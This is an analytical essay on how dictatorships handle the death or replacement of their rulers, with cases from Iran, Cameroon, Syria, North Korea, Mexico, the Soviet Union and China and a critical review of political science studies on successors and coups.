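Two Iranian supreme leaders have died in office. When Ruhollah Khomeini died of illness in June 1989, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the supreme leader, chose Ali Khamenei within a day. Foreign enemies killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, in the middle of a war, and the assembly named his son Mojtaba in early March. By the standard of the 2016 study, the regime will count as having survived only if it lasts until the end of 2027, and the case doesn't belong among natural deaths anyway. If the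 regime falls, it will be hard to separate the effects of the succession from those of the bombing.

The table leaves out President Ebrahim Raisi of Iran, who died in a helicopter crash in May 2024. Khamenei held supreme power, so Raisi's death did not change who ruled the country. Iranians elected a new president within two months.

Other killings of rulers have had worse consequences than those in Chad and Iran. Gunmen murdered Jovenel Moïse, who was ruling Haiti by decree, in July 2021. Politicians disputed who should lead the government, the country held no national election in the next four years, and gangs took over most of the capital. Gangs were already powerful before he died, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the killing caused.

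### Why the modern figures look milder

Only about 13 percent of modern dictatorships collapsed after a ruler died naturally in office. In medieval Europe, domestic rivals deposed 49 percent of elected kings and 16 percent of those under primogeniture, but these figures measure how often rulers lost power, not how often regimes fell after a ruler's death.

Most of the dictators in Svolik's data who left office did so unconstitutionally, so modern dictators were no safer from deposition than medieval kings. The study of natural deaths excludes these dictators, whereas the medieval deposition rates include deposed kings.

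The better medieval comparison is Kokkonen and Sundell's finding that monarchs' natural deaths substantially increased the risk of civil war. This is compatible with a calm modern record, since a risk can triple and still be small. Kokkonen and Sundell could detect such an increase because they studied eight centuries of royal deaths, while Jones and Olken had only 57 deaths.

Selection is probably also stronger in the modern data. A king under primogeniture normally ruled until he died, whether or not his court was united. In Jones and Olken's data, only about 6 percent of periods of leadership ended in a natural or accidental death. Many of the other leaders were democratic leaders who lost elections or reached the end of their terms, but modern autocrats who died in office were still a more unusual group than kings who died on the throne.

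Some of the improvement is probably real. A medieval duke had his own castles and soldiers, which he kept when the king died and could use to back a claimant. A modern minister or general usually owes his power to his office, and he may lose it if the regime breaks up. Modern elites can also choose an experienced adult, whereas inheritance could put a nine-year-old on a medieval throne. And foreign rulers no longer inherit claims to each other's countries, so a disputed succession is less likely to bring an invasion like William's of England in 1066.

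## Named successors and sons as heirs in modern dictatorships

Officials who hope to avoid a struggle after a dictator's death want to know in advance who will take over. A constitution may specify which officeholder succeeds the ruler, usually the vice president. The ruler may appoint somebody to that office or leave it empty. Or he may groom one of his children to succeed him, whatever the constitution says.

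These arrangements often fail, as they have in Cameroon. President Paul Biya, who is 93, has ruled since 1982. In 2026 parliament voted 200 to 16 to restore the office of vice president. The vice president succeeds automatically if the president dies, resigns or becomes permanently incapable, but Tardzenyuy objects that the president alone appoints and dismisses him. *Cameroon's President Went Abroad for Months* (Warner, 2026) reports that four months later Biya had still not appointed anyone, although he had just spent 73 days in a Geneva hotel. If he dies with the post empty, the president of the Senate takes over until a snap election.

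Cameroon therefore has a succession rule but no successor. Biya's son Franck is a possible heir, but Warner thinks he is unlikely to inherit. Franck has no background in politics or the security services, he has spent much of his adult life abroad, and his stepmother supports his chief rival, who runs the president's office.

Some succession rules name only a caretaker. In South Sudan, the vice president takes over temporarily and the president's party nominates a replacement within 14 days, according to PeaceRep. The rule leaves the contest over who replaces the president to the party.

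### Why most dictators name nobody

*Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman 2023) covers autocracies in about 100 countries up to 2006. They had a vice president in only 20 percent of country-years, compared with a legislature in 77 percent and a ruling party in 70 percent. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee 2026), an undergraduate thesis, finds formal successors about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and hereditary succession about 3 percent of the time. The 20 and 21 percent figures aren't independent evidence, because Lee relies partly on the same cabinet records as Sharman.

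Both figures leave out informal heirs. Kim Jong Il of North Korea did not reveal his son's name to the public until the year before he died. Sharman also counts only vice presidents, though some constitutions name the prime minister or the speaker of parliament as the successor.

The crown-prince problem gives every ruler a reason to hesitate to name a successor, and Biya also has a personal reason. His predecessor, Ahmadou Ahidjo, resigned in 1982 and handed him the presidency, but stayed on as head of the ruling party. Within a year the two had fallen out and Ahidjo was in exile. In 1984 a court sentenced Ahidjo to death in his absence, and a few weeks later soldiers of the Republican Guard tried to overthrow Biya. Warner traces Biya's methods to that coup attempt. Since then, Biya has balanced the army, the gendarmerie, the Presidential Guard and an elite battalion against one another,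 so that none can move against him without risking resistance from the rest. This protects him from a coup, but after his death rival claimants could each control one of these forces.

A ruler who names a successor also shows his other ambitious ministers that they will probably never rule by peaceful means. Sharman and Lee both think scholars have neglected these disappointed men, who may strike before the successor has built up his power. A ruler with an obvious replacement is also easier to do without. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that the lack of an alternative may be the biggest reason Vladimir Putin has stayed in power.

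Because successors are rare, Lee concludes that they usually endanger the ruler. If they protected him, Lee argues, they should be about as common as legislatures. But a successor who endangers a ruler at 50 may be useful to the same ruler at 80, as in Zhou's model. Rulers would then have no successor in most years, even if every ruler eventually gained from naming one. The 21 percent figure describes what rulers do in an average year, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if more of them named an heir.

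### Succession rules and coups

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictatorships with institutionalised succession rules have fewer coup attempts. They argue that such rules give members of the elite who can expect to rise a reason to wait. The rules also make plotters trust each other less, because someone who betrays a plot may move up the line of succession when the ruler punishes the others.

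A small change in trust can matter a lot. Suppose that a coup needs five plotters and that each keeps the secret with probability $r$, independently of the others. The plot stays secret with probability

$$r^5$$

If $r$ is 0.9, this is 59 percent. If the hope of promotion lowers $r$ to 0.8, it falls to 33 percent.

Even if a ruler faces fewer coups, the handover after him can still be violent. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, therefore sets two requirements for a succession rule. It must let the ruler leave office without being overthrown (peaceful exit) and make the successor strong enough to take office without a fight (peaceful entry). By her count, as Lee reports it, more than half of the leadership transitions in dictatorships between 1946 and 2014 were violent.

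Meng argues that the best succession rule names the vice president, because it both protects the ruler and helps prevent a fight over power when he dies. A vice president who expects to inherit has a reason to defend the ruler, as in Konrad and Mui's barrier effect. He also has a budget, staff and jobs to hand out, which deter other factions from challenging him after the ruler's death. Using her own data on the constitutions of African autocracies, Meng finds that regimes with such a rule were more likely to have peaceful transitions. She thinks naming a successor who has no power base is ineffective.

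Kenyan politicians took their constitution's succession rule seriously. In 1976 a group close to President Jomo Kenyatta campaigned to change the constitution so that Vice President Daniel arap Moi would not take over automatically. They would have had little reason to do this if they had expected the rule to be ignored. The campaign failed, and when Kenyatta died in August 1978, Moi became acting president and then president without a fight.

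Successors with weaker offices have often been passed over, as the chairman of the Senate was in Uzbekistan and the speaker of parliament was in Chad. In Togo, the speaker was abroad when President Eyadéma died, and the army installed Eyadéma's son before the speaker could return. Ivory Coast is an exception. After Félix Houphouët-Boigny died in 1993, the speaker, Henri Konan Bédié, held a weaker office than the prime minister, Alassane Ouattara, but won their fight over the presidency within days. The Habari Network attributes the fight to an ambiguous constitution.

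Meng emphasizes vice presidents over heredity and parties, two common explanations for orderly succession in dictatorships. Heredity is too rare to explain most peaceful transitions. In *The Autocrat’s Gambit, with Anne Meng*, an episode of the Scope Conditions podcast, she argues that many parties look like constraints on the ruler but don't change who holds real power. She came to regard parties and legislatures as mostly unimportant compared with succession rules and cabinet appointments. Her objection would not apply to a party that actually chooses the leader.

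### Do secure rulers write the rules?

Succession rules could be linked to fewer coups even if they did nothing to prevent them. Suppose 100 secure regimes each have a 2 percent risk of a coup per year, and 100 insecure ones each have a 10 percent risk. Having a vice president changes neither risk, but secure rulers are more likely to appoint one.

| | With a vice president | Without one |
|---|---|---|
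| Secure regimes | 60 | 40 |
| Insecure regimes | 20 | 80 |
| Expected coups in a year | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Coup rate | 4.0% | 7.3% |

A researcher who compared the two columns would conclude that vice presidents nearly halve the risk of a coup.

Sharman thinks secure rulers are more likely to name a successor, because they can use the office to reward an ally, while insecure rulers can't risk strengthening a potential rival. Meng instead expects succession rules to be most common where rulers are in danger, because a ruler who already anticipates a smooth succession has no reason to write one. If she is right, simply comparing rulers with and without succession rules makes the rules look less useful than they are.

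To decide between these views, Sharman first estimated each country's risk of a successful coup in each year. The estimates come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years by features such as the leader's age, the size of the economy and whether there is a ruling party. The model works fairly well. Given one year with a coup and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the coup year about 89 percent of the time.

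Sharman then compared each country with itself over time. When a country's coup risk was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of having a vice president was 3.8 to 5.5 points lower. Coup risk within a country typically changed by only about 5 points, which corresponds to a 2 or 3 point change in the chance of having a vice president. The direction of this relationship supports Sharman's view over Meng's, but coup risk explains very little of why countries gain or lose a vice president.

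Some of the relationship may also have causes other than rulers' caution. In El Salvador, Sharman's main illustration, the estimated risk rose from almost nothing in 1975 to 20 percent in 1979, when officers staged a coup, and to 45 percent the next year. The new junta suspended the vice presidency as it took power and did not fill it again until December 1980. The post was empty because of the coup, not because a ruler had considered the danger and decided against appointing a deputy. Cases like this would produce Sharman's result even if no sitting ruler ever left the office empty out of fear.

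The result also concerns people in office, not constitutional rules. Biya wrote a vice presidency into Cameroon's constitution but has left the post vacant, so Sharman's data would record the country in September 2026 as having no vice president, just like a country whose constitution does not mention one. Perhaps endangered rulers write succession rules, as Meng believes, and then leave the post vacant, as Sharman's figures suggest.

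Frantz and Stein tried to deal with the problem by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a country has a succession rule but has no other influence on coups. A researcher might use a country's colonial past, for example. According to The Habari Network, many former British colonies in Africa let a vice president take over, while former French colonies mostly copied France's constitution, which has no vice president. But colonial history also influenced coups in other ways, because France kept troops in several of its former colonies and sometimes used them to rescue or remove presidents. If the former French colonies had more coups, the lack of a vice president might not be the reason. Any instrument could have this kind of problem, and no statistical test can fully rule it out.

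The same difference in constitutions is a problem for Meng's African evidence, since comparing regimes with and without vice presidents partly means comparing former British colonies with former French ones. Frantz and Stein's finding held up in several kinds of model, so succession rules probably discourage some coups, but it is much less certain how many.

### When a son inherits

Presidents and party leaders have passed power to their sons even where no law provided for it. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) studied 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War who had held power for at least three years. It identified 22 cases in which a son could have inherited, and divided them by whether the ruler predated his party.

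| | Cases | Sons who took office |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler came before the party | 7 | 5 |
| Party came before the ruler | 15 | 3 |

Brownlee's explanation builds on Tullock's view that hereditary succession spares the elite a power struggle. If a party has already chosen one ruler, the elite know it can choose another, so the son is not the only obvious candidate.

Brownlee's figure of 77 percent comes from predicting that a son succeeds where the ruler came before the party and that someone else succeeds where the party came first, which is right in 17 of 22 cases. Predicting that no son ever inherits would be right in 14 cases, or 64 percent, so the 77 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Still, if the order of ruler and party made no difference, a gap between the two groups at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

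In the first group, five rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. But Brownlee excludes fathers who fell before the succession, so this record doesn't show that grooming a son is safe. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania seemed likely to leave power to his son Nicu, and Saddam Hussein of Iraq to his son Qusay. A revolution removed Ceaușescu in 1989, and an American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003. Brownlee leaves them out because the plans for the sons did not directly cause either fall. That is reasonable for his question, but an estimate of how likely a dictator's son is to inherit should include them.

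Brownlee also gives examples of relatives who were less patient than sons. Rafael Trujillo's brother plotted against him in the Dominican Republic in the 1930s, and Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Tullock would have expected trouble from the brother, but Obiang was 18 years younger than his uncle, nearly the age gap between a father and son, so he could have waited to succeed him.

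Successions since 2007 give Brownlee's theory mixed support. Omar Bongo of Gabon founded his party after he became president, and his son Ali succeeded him in 2009, as the theory predicts, though officers overthrew Ali in 2023. Cambodia's ruling party was in power before Hun Sen became prime minister, but he passed the office to his son Hun Manet in 2023, contrary to the theory.

### North Korea

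Kim Il Sung spent about twenty years preparing his son Kim Jong Il for power. Kim Jong Il took senior party posts in the 1970s, appeared in public as the likely heir at the 1980 party congress and became commander of the army in 1991. When his father died in July 1994, he already ran much of the state.

Kim Jong Un had far less time to prepare than his father had. Kim Jong Il had a stroke in 2008, made his son a general in September 2010 and died in December 2011, when Kim Jong Un was still in his twenties. By the reasoning behind Meng's entry test, the new ruler should have been easy to push aside.

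Goldring and Ward (2025) explain in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* how such an heir survives. The old ruler's closest associates have the most experience and the best connections, so they are the most able to control or replace a young successor. The old ruler therefore builds up a group of officials from outside that circle who will support the successor. Once in office, the successor relies on this group while he sidelines his father's associates. Later he turns on members of his own group as well.

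Kim Jong Un dismissed the chief of the army's general staff in 2012. In December 2013 he had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed. Jang had been one of the most powerful men in the country and had helped manage the handover of power. Kim's older half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, who lived abroad, was killed in 2017 when two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. American and South Korean officials blamed the North Korean government.

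Since 2022 Kim has appeared in public with his young daughter, Kim Ju Ae. In 2023 the South Korean analyst Cheong Seong-chang argued that Kim had already chosen her internally as his successor. She would be the fourth member of the family to rule and the first woman. She is too young to threaten her father for many years, but she would need protectors if he died soon.

### Syria

Hafez al-Assad seized power in Syria in 1970, when the Ba'ath Party had already ruled for seven years. By Brownlee's reasoning, the elite therefore had an alternative to his family. His brother Rifaat, who commanded troops around Damascus, was the first relative to try to succeed him, and made his bid after Hafez fell seriously ill in November 1983. Hafez recovered and sent Rifaat into exile.

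Hafez then groomed his eldest son, Bassel, who died in a car crash in 1994. He next chose Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and called him home. Hafez gave him a military career and spent his own last years retiring generals who might object. On the day Hafez died, 10 June 2000, parliament lowered the constitution's minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, which was Bashar's age. Bashar took office in July without a coup or a war.

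The regime did not face a serious threat until 2011, when Bashar's forces fired on protesters and a civil war began. Russia and Iran helped him win back most of the large cities. In late November 2024 rebels attacked from the north-west, and the army largely stopped fighting. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December and Bashar fled to Moscow, ending his family's 54-year rule. The rebel leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025.

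The handover from Hafez to Bashar al-Assad in 2000 may have contributed to the regime's fall 24 years later, though it would be a stretch to call that fall a delayed succession crisis. Egypt's generals gave up their president in 2011 and kept most of their power, while Syrian commanders who owed their positions to the Assads had no agreed way to replace Bashar. A hereditary regime also depends on the heir it gets, and Bashar was his father's second choice.

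### A son in Iran

Mojtaba Khamenei's rise in 2026 is more surprising than the Syrian case because the founders of the Islamic Republic overthrew a hereditary monarchy. Mojtaba had worked in his father's office for years but held no formal government post. Millennium Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei, presumed next supreme leader of Iran?* interprets the title of ayatollah he received in 2022 as a sign that he was being groomed to succeed his father.

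Aslan (2026), in *Iran’s dynastic power shift could prove more damaging than regime change*, argues that a hereditary succession threatens the regime's claim to religious legitimacy and could harm the regime more in the long run than the bombing did. Oghbai (2026), in *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials*, writes that the clergy were still trying to establish Mojtaba Khamenei's standing months after his selection, but Oghbai's publisher is an exiled opposition group with an interest in making him look weak.

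He may not be governing much either. Perry (2026) reports in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that Israeli officials believed in August 2026 that he was still badly wounded from the strike that killed his father. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Revolutionary Guards might be making the main decisions. These claims come from Iran's enemies and defectors, but they could be true. Commanders who want to keep power may prefer an heir too weak to take it from them.

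### Kazakhstan: the successor turns on his patron

Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led Kazakhstan for 29 years, tried to supervise his own succession. In March 2019 he resigned as president in favour of Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the speaker of the upper house. Nazarbayev remained chairman of the Security Council and held so much influence that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz still count him as the country's real leader. Many observers thought Putin might copy the arrangement.

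In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off large protests, and more than 200 people died in the violence that followed. Tokayev used the crisis to take over the Security Council. He had Nazarbayev's ally Karim Massimov, the intelligence chief, arrested. Other members of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, and Nazarbayev's family lost much of its wealth and status.

The presidency gave Tokayev the legal power to command and dismiss officials, while Nazarbayev's influence lasted only as long as people expected others to obey him. Tokayev could therefore threaten Nazarbayev, even though Nazarbayev had chosen a career diplomat without a large following of his own. In Zhou's model, a worried ruler can still strip the successor of his title, but Nazarbayev had given up that power.

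### Egypt: the elite rejects the son

Hosni Mubarak governed Egypt for almost thirty years without a vice president. His son Gamal, a former banker, rose through the ruling party after 2000 and brought wealthy businessmen into its leadership. Most Egyptians assumed Mubarak wanted Gamal to succeed him, although he never announced it.

By Brownlee's reasoning, Gamal had a good chance of succeeding Mubarak, because the ruling party had never selected a ruler. Anwar Sadat had made Mubarak his vice president in 1975, three years before founding the party. But the military also had a claim to choose the president. Every president since the monarchy fell had been a military officer, and Gamal was not. His allies' plans to privatise state companies also worried generals whose own businesses had special privileges.

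When mass protests began in January 2011, the army declined to crush them. Mubarak finally appointed a vice president, the intelligence chief Omar Suleiman, on 29 January, but resigned on 11 February and handed power to a council of generals. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that many observers trace discontent within the elite to the plan for Gamal to succeed his father. The plan can't explain the whole revolt, since protesters were also angry about police brutality, and Tunisians had just driven out their own president. It helps more to explain why the generals did so little to save Mubarak, a fellow officer.

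### Zimbabwe: the army acts before the wife can inherit

Robert Mugabe created the office of vice president in 1987, when his power was near its peak and he had just absorbed the main opposition party. A second vice presidency followed in 1990, and he used it to reward that party's former leaders. From 2004 he also played possible successors against each other. Sharman observes that he kept the candidate closest to him out of the vice presidency and gave it to a rival. Joice Mujuru held the post while Emmerson Mnangagwa was excluded. In 2014 Mnangagwa replaced her, and Mugabe's wife, Grace, became the other contender.

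The method worked as long as neither side was sure it would lose. On 6 November 2017 Mugabe, aged 93, dismissed Mnangagwa, leaving Grace the obvious heir. Mnangagwa had fought in the war of independence and had strong support in the army. Grace had neither advantage, and the officers who had backed Mnangagwa could expect to lose their positions if she took power. Soldiers seized the capital on the night of 14 November, and Mugabe resigned a week later.

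Waiting had become pointless for Mnangagwa and his supporters, so even a risky coup was better than doing nothing. They also had no time to see whether Mugabe would change his mind, because at his age the succession might come within months. The ruling party remained in power under Mnangagwa, who retired Constantino Chiwenga, the general behind the takeover, from the military and made him vice president.

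## How ruling parties handle succession

Zimbabwe's ruling party survived Mugabe's fall, although soldiers decided who would lead it next. A ruling party is one that controls appointments and policy in a dictatorship and can exist without its current leader. In principle, it can settle a succession without soldiers. Its rules establish who may choose the next leader, so ministers and generals don't have to guess whom the others will back. Those who lose can keep their careers and try again later, because the party will outlast the new leader.

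### Why losers might accept the result

Generals Aldo and Bruno each valued the throne at 100 and second place at 40. A surprise attack was worth 30 to the attacker and −30 to the victim. If Bruno accepts second place, he risks an attack by Aldo. He should accept only if he puts that risk below $z$, where

$$40(1-z) - 30z = 30$$

which gives $z$ = 14 percent. Now suppose both men belong to a party whose leaders retire after ten years, and Bruno has a 40 percent chance of being next. Second place is then worth 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64 to him, and $z$ rises to 36 percent. Bruno still doesn't trust Aldo, but it takes much more suspicion to make him attack.

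Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, gave an early version of this argument. Factions in a single-party regime compete over policy and leadership, but each is better off sharing office with its rivals than losing it. Military rulers are more likely to give up power when they disagree, because they can return to the barracks and most care more about keeping the army united than about staying in office. By her count, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and single-party regimes 23.

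A few long-lived regimes can raise an average like this. If eight parties ruled for 12 years each and two for 70, the average would be 23.6 years, even though most lasted little longer than a typical junta. Mexico's ruling party held power for 71 years and the Soviet party for 74.

A dictator can promise his ministers a career and then dismiss them. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that ministers will believe the promise only if the party controls access to political posts and they expect it to last. The dictator benefits too, because ministers with secure prospects have less reason to plot against him. The argument is partly circular, since a party lasts because its members expect it to. Once they begin to doubt that it will, the promise loses its value and the party may collapse.

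Milan Svolik emphasises that ruling parties give junior members tedious, poorly paid work and reserve the good jobs for later. Middle-aged officials therefore have more to lose if the regime falls than they would if the party spread the same rewards evenly. Suppose a member loses 2 units a year for ten years and then gains 6 a year for twenty, a net gain of 100. After the first ten years, he still has 120 to look forward to. If the party had spread the 100 evenly over the thirty years, he would have only 67 left.

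These officials matter because, as Svolik found, insiders carry out most unconstitutional removals of dictators. Between 1946 and 2008, 205 dictators fell to coups and 32 to popular uprisings. But these figures combine dictatorships with and without strong parties, so they don't show how much a party helps.

### Tanzania and Guinea

Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship*, doubts that a party is enough. She compares two African countries that looked very similar after independence.

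| | Tanzania under Julius Nyerere | Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré |
|---|---|---|
| Single ruling party, legislature, regular elections | Yes | Yes |
| Successor under the constitution | The vice president | No clear procedure |
| Term limit | Two terms | None |
| Senior posts | Regularly filled, with few changes of vice president | No prime minister or defence minister for over half his rule |
| How the founding president left | Retired in 1985 | Died in 1984 |
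| What followed | His successor took office and the party still rules | The army seized power and dissolved the party |

Touré died after emergency heart surgery in Cleveland, before his colleagues had settled on a successor. Lansana Conté led the coup that followed, and his own death in 2008 set off another.

Meng argues more broadly that ruling parties are too common to explain which regimes survive. Dictators had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008, yet 44 percent of leadership transitions in those years were not peaceful. If transitions were equally frequent with and without a party, at least 31 percent of all transitions were non-peaceful ones in regimes with a party. The true figure may be lower, because juntas without parties probably changed leaders more often.

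In her view, binding rules and real posts for the leader's rivals together protect a regime. A vice president or defence minister who stays in office for years builds a following, and others can rally around him if the president breaks his promises. Meng and colleagues therefore distinguish sharing money from sharing power. In 2006, special commissions of United Russia, Vladimir Putin's party, decided how to allocate social projects funded by oil. This gave party members access to money but no means of replacing Putin.

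Wescott's (2021) review of Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* summarises evidence from 46 African countries, where regimes with succession rules and stable senior posts lasted longer and had fewer coup attempts. Meng expects endangered rulers to accept such limits, while Wescott reports her view that strong leaders, such as the founders of new nations, can rule as they please. Nyerere doesn't fit this explanation well, since he was as much a founding father as Touré.

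Party theorists can reply that Guinea's party was a party only in name, because Touré used it to spread his own ideas and it gave nobody else power. Tanzania's party, by contrast, may have made the rules work. By many accounts, Nyerere first wanted Salim Ahmed Salim to succeed him, but opposition within the party helped Ali Hassan Mwinyi win the nomination. If so, the party could already refuse its founder's choice, and the constitution partly recorded an existing balance of power.

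This reply is useful only if people can tell a strong party from a weak one before the leader dies. Meng quotes Samuel Huntington's test, that an organisation becomes more institutionalised each time it replaces its leaders peacefully. But a party still led by its founder has never replaced a leader, so the test can't be used to predict whether the party will outlast him.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Nyerere was alive to help his successor and remained party chairman until 1990, whereas Touré died suddenly. Tanzania did not face a comparable test until Magufuli died in 2021. The handover that followed was orderly, which supports both Meng and the party theorists.

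### Mexico: one term and no second chance

Mexico's ruling party, later named the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), grew out of a succession crisis. President-elect Álvaro Obregón had changed the constitution so that he could return to office, and an assassin shot him in July 1928. Plutarco Elías Calles, who was president at the time, founded the party the next year to hold the revolutionary generals together.

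Under the rules that developed, a president served one six-year term and chose the party's next candidate, who then won the election. Calles tried to govern through his successors until President Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him to the United States in 1936.

The single term changed the crown prince's calculation. An heir to a king loses years on the throne by waiting, but a Mexican heir would get six years whether he waited or not. With $p$ as the chance that a coup succeeds and $q$ as the chance of inheriting, he strikes if

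$$p \times 6 > q \times 6$$

or simply if $p > q$. Presidents revealed their choice only near the end of their term, so the heir had little time to wait and little reason to doubt that he would inherit.

However, an heir who seized power might ignore the single-term limit. If he could then rule for 25 years and his coup had an even chance of success, he could expect an average of 12.5 years in office, compared with 5.4 if he waited for a six-year term that he had a 90 percent chance of inheriting. The limit therefore discouraged coups only because heirs expected the party to enforce it against everyone. When President Miguel Alemán considered a second term before the 1952 election, former president Cárdenas encouraged discontented party members to support another candidate. Alemán gave up the idea and accepted a compromise successor.

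The rule also gave the losers another chance. A minister with a one-in-five chance at each succession, and two successions before he was too old, had a 36 percent chance of becoming president. Meanwhile, he could hope for a governorship or an ambassadorship.

All eleven Mexican presidents from 1934 to 2000 served their full terms. The average dictatorship since 1950 has faced a coup risk of about 5.2 percent a year, and a country with that risk would have only about a 3 percent chance of going 66 years without a coup. Mexico is famous because its system worked, so this calculation exaggerates how surprising its record is, but luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

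The president's free choice of successor was the weak point. In 1987 Miguel de la Madrid chose Carlos Salinas, and several prominent members left the party. One of them, Cárdenas's son Cuauhtémoc, ran against Salinas in 1988 and lost an election that many Mexicans believe was stolen. Six years later a gunman murdered Salinas's chosen successor, Luis Donaldo Colosio. Salinas named a replacement within a week, and the party stayed in power until it lost the presidential election of 2000.

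### The Soviet Union: a party without a timetable

The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party formally elected the party's leader, who had no fixed term and no official heir. Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko died in office. Colleagues removed Malenkov and Khrushchev, and Gorbachev resigned in 1991 as the state dissolved.

When Stalin died in March 1953, Malenkov became head of government and the senior party secretary. His colleagues made him give up the party post within ten days. In June they arrested Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police, and in December they had him shot. Khrushchev used the party post to promote his supporters, and Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955.

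The party also had two bodies that could claim the right to choose the leader. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, the small group of top leaders, voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do this, and military aircraft flew its members to Moscow. Many of them owed their careers to him, and the committee kept him in office. In October 1964 Brezhnev and his allies secured the Central Committee's support before moving against Khrushchev, who retired without resisting.

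By then losing was no longer fatal. Malenkov ended up managing a power station in Kazakhstan, and Khrushchev received a pension. Rivals had less reason to attack first out of fear, but they also risked less by attacking. If Bruno loses nothing when defeated, instead of 100, attacking first is worth 65 to him, more than the 40 he gets from second place. This may be why Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him twice in seven years.

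Brezhnev kept his colleagues loyal by letting them stay in their jobs into old age. After he died in November 1982, the party chose Yuri Andropov, who was 68, and then Konstantin Chernenko, who was 72. An elderly leader is an easy compromise because his rivals won't have to wait long, but three leaders died in 28 months. Each handover was peaceful. The day after Chernenko died, the Central Committee elected Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54.

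Orderly successions did not save the Soviet regime. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party's hold on the country, and in August 1991 his vice president, Gennady Yanayev, fronted a failed coup against him. Kalyvas (1999) notes in *The Decay and Breakdown of Communist One-Party Systems* that scholars failed to foresee the collapse of communism but made it look inevitable afterwards. Before 1991 they could have cited Gorbachev's smooth election as evidence that the system was sound.

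### China: norms that the leader could drop

Mao Zedong outlived two intended heirs. Liu Shaoqi died in detention in 1969. Lin Biao, whom the party's charter named as the next leader, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. When Mao died in September 1976, his last choice, Hua Guofeng, took over and within a month had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested. Deng Xiaoping then pushed Hua aside.

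Deng and his colleagues wanted to prevent another Mao. They introduced collective leadership, limits on time in office and regular generational change, according to the sinologist Martin Hála, quoted in 24hod.sk's *Čo bude, keď sa Si Ťin-pching pominie?* (2026). The next leader usually joined the top ranks about five years before he took over. These norms took time to settle, and Deng himself forced out two party chiefs, in 1987 and 1989. But Jiang Zemin handed the party to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in 2012.

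China's presidency, a largely ceremonial post, had a formal limit of two terms, while the more powerful post of party general secretary was limited only by custom. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential limit by 2,958 votes to 2. This vote makes it hard to accept Meng's description of China as an institutionalised regime whose constitution stands above both the leader and the party.

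Xi is 73. In October 2026, the Central Committee set the next party congress for the second half of 2027, and observers widely expect him to take a fourth term there, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. He would be 79 when that term ended.

The Central Committee, which would have to elect Xi's successor, has shrunk. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. That is about 74 percent of the 376 people who, according to The Straits Times' *CPC fifth plenum*, joined the committee in 2022. Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the full members. Of the seven men on the commission that controls the armed forces, only Xi and his deputy, Zhang Shengmin, remain.

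On 24 November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, for suspected severe violations of discipline and laws (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). He is the fourth of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022 to come under investigation since 2025 (The Straits Times, *China probes Shanghai party boss, Politburo's Chen Jining*). Shanghai party chiefs have often risen to the top leadership. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, writes that some observers had considered Chen a possible successor, and sees his fall as an example of the crown-prince problem. That is possible, but there is no public evidence that Xi removed Chen for this reason, and the purge has also caught many officials whom nobody expected to lead China.

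The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen thinks a generally recognised successor to Xi Jinping is unlikely to emerge before the congress, but he sees a group of candidates forming as officials born in the 1970s take over provincial governments. Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises his article.

If Xi died before then, the constitution would make Vice President Han Zheng president. Han is 72 and left the Politburo in 2022, so he would have the title without much power. The Central Committee would still have to elect a general secretary, and somebody would have to take command of the army.

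### Retired leaders as a check

Cárdenas could stop Alemán because he was a former president with followers of his own. The political scientists Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie tested in 2024 whether retired leaders regularly restrain their successors in this way. They argue that a respected predecessor gives elites someone to rally around. He may also have placed allies in important posts, or chosen the man who will follow his successor, as Deng did with Hu Jintao.

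To measure a ruler's power, they counted how many new publications in Google Books mentioned him each year and compared this with the count for the most-mentioned living politician who had never led the country:

$$\text{power} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{publications that mention the ruler}}{\text{publications that mention the other politician}}\right)$$

A ruler with 300 mentions whose next most-mentioned colleague has 100 scores 1.1, about the average. The measure of a retired leader's strength is his average score in office.

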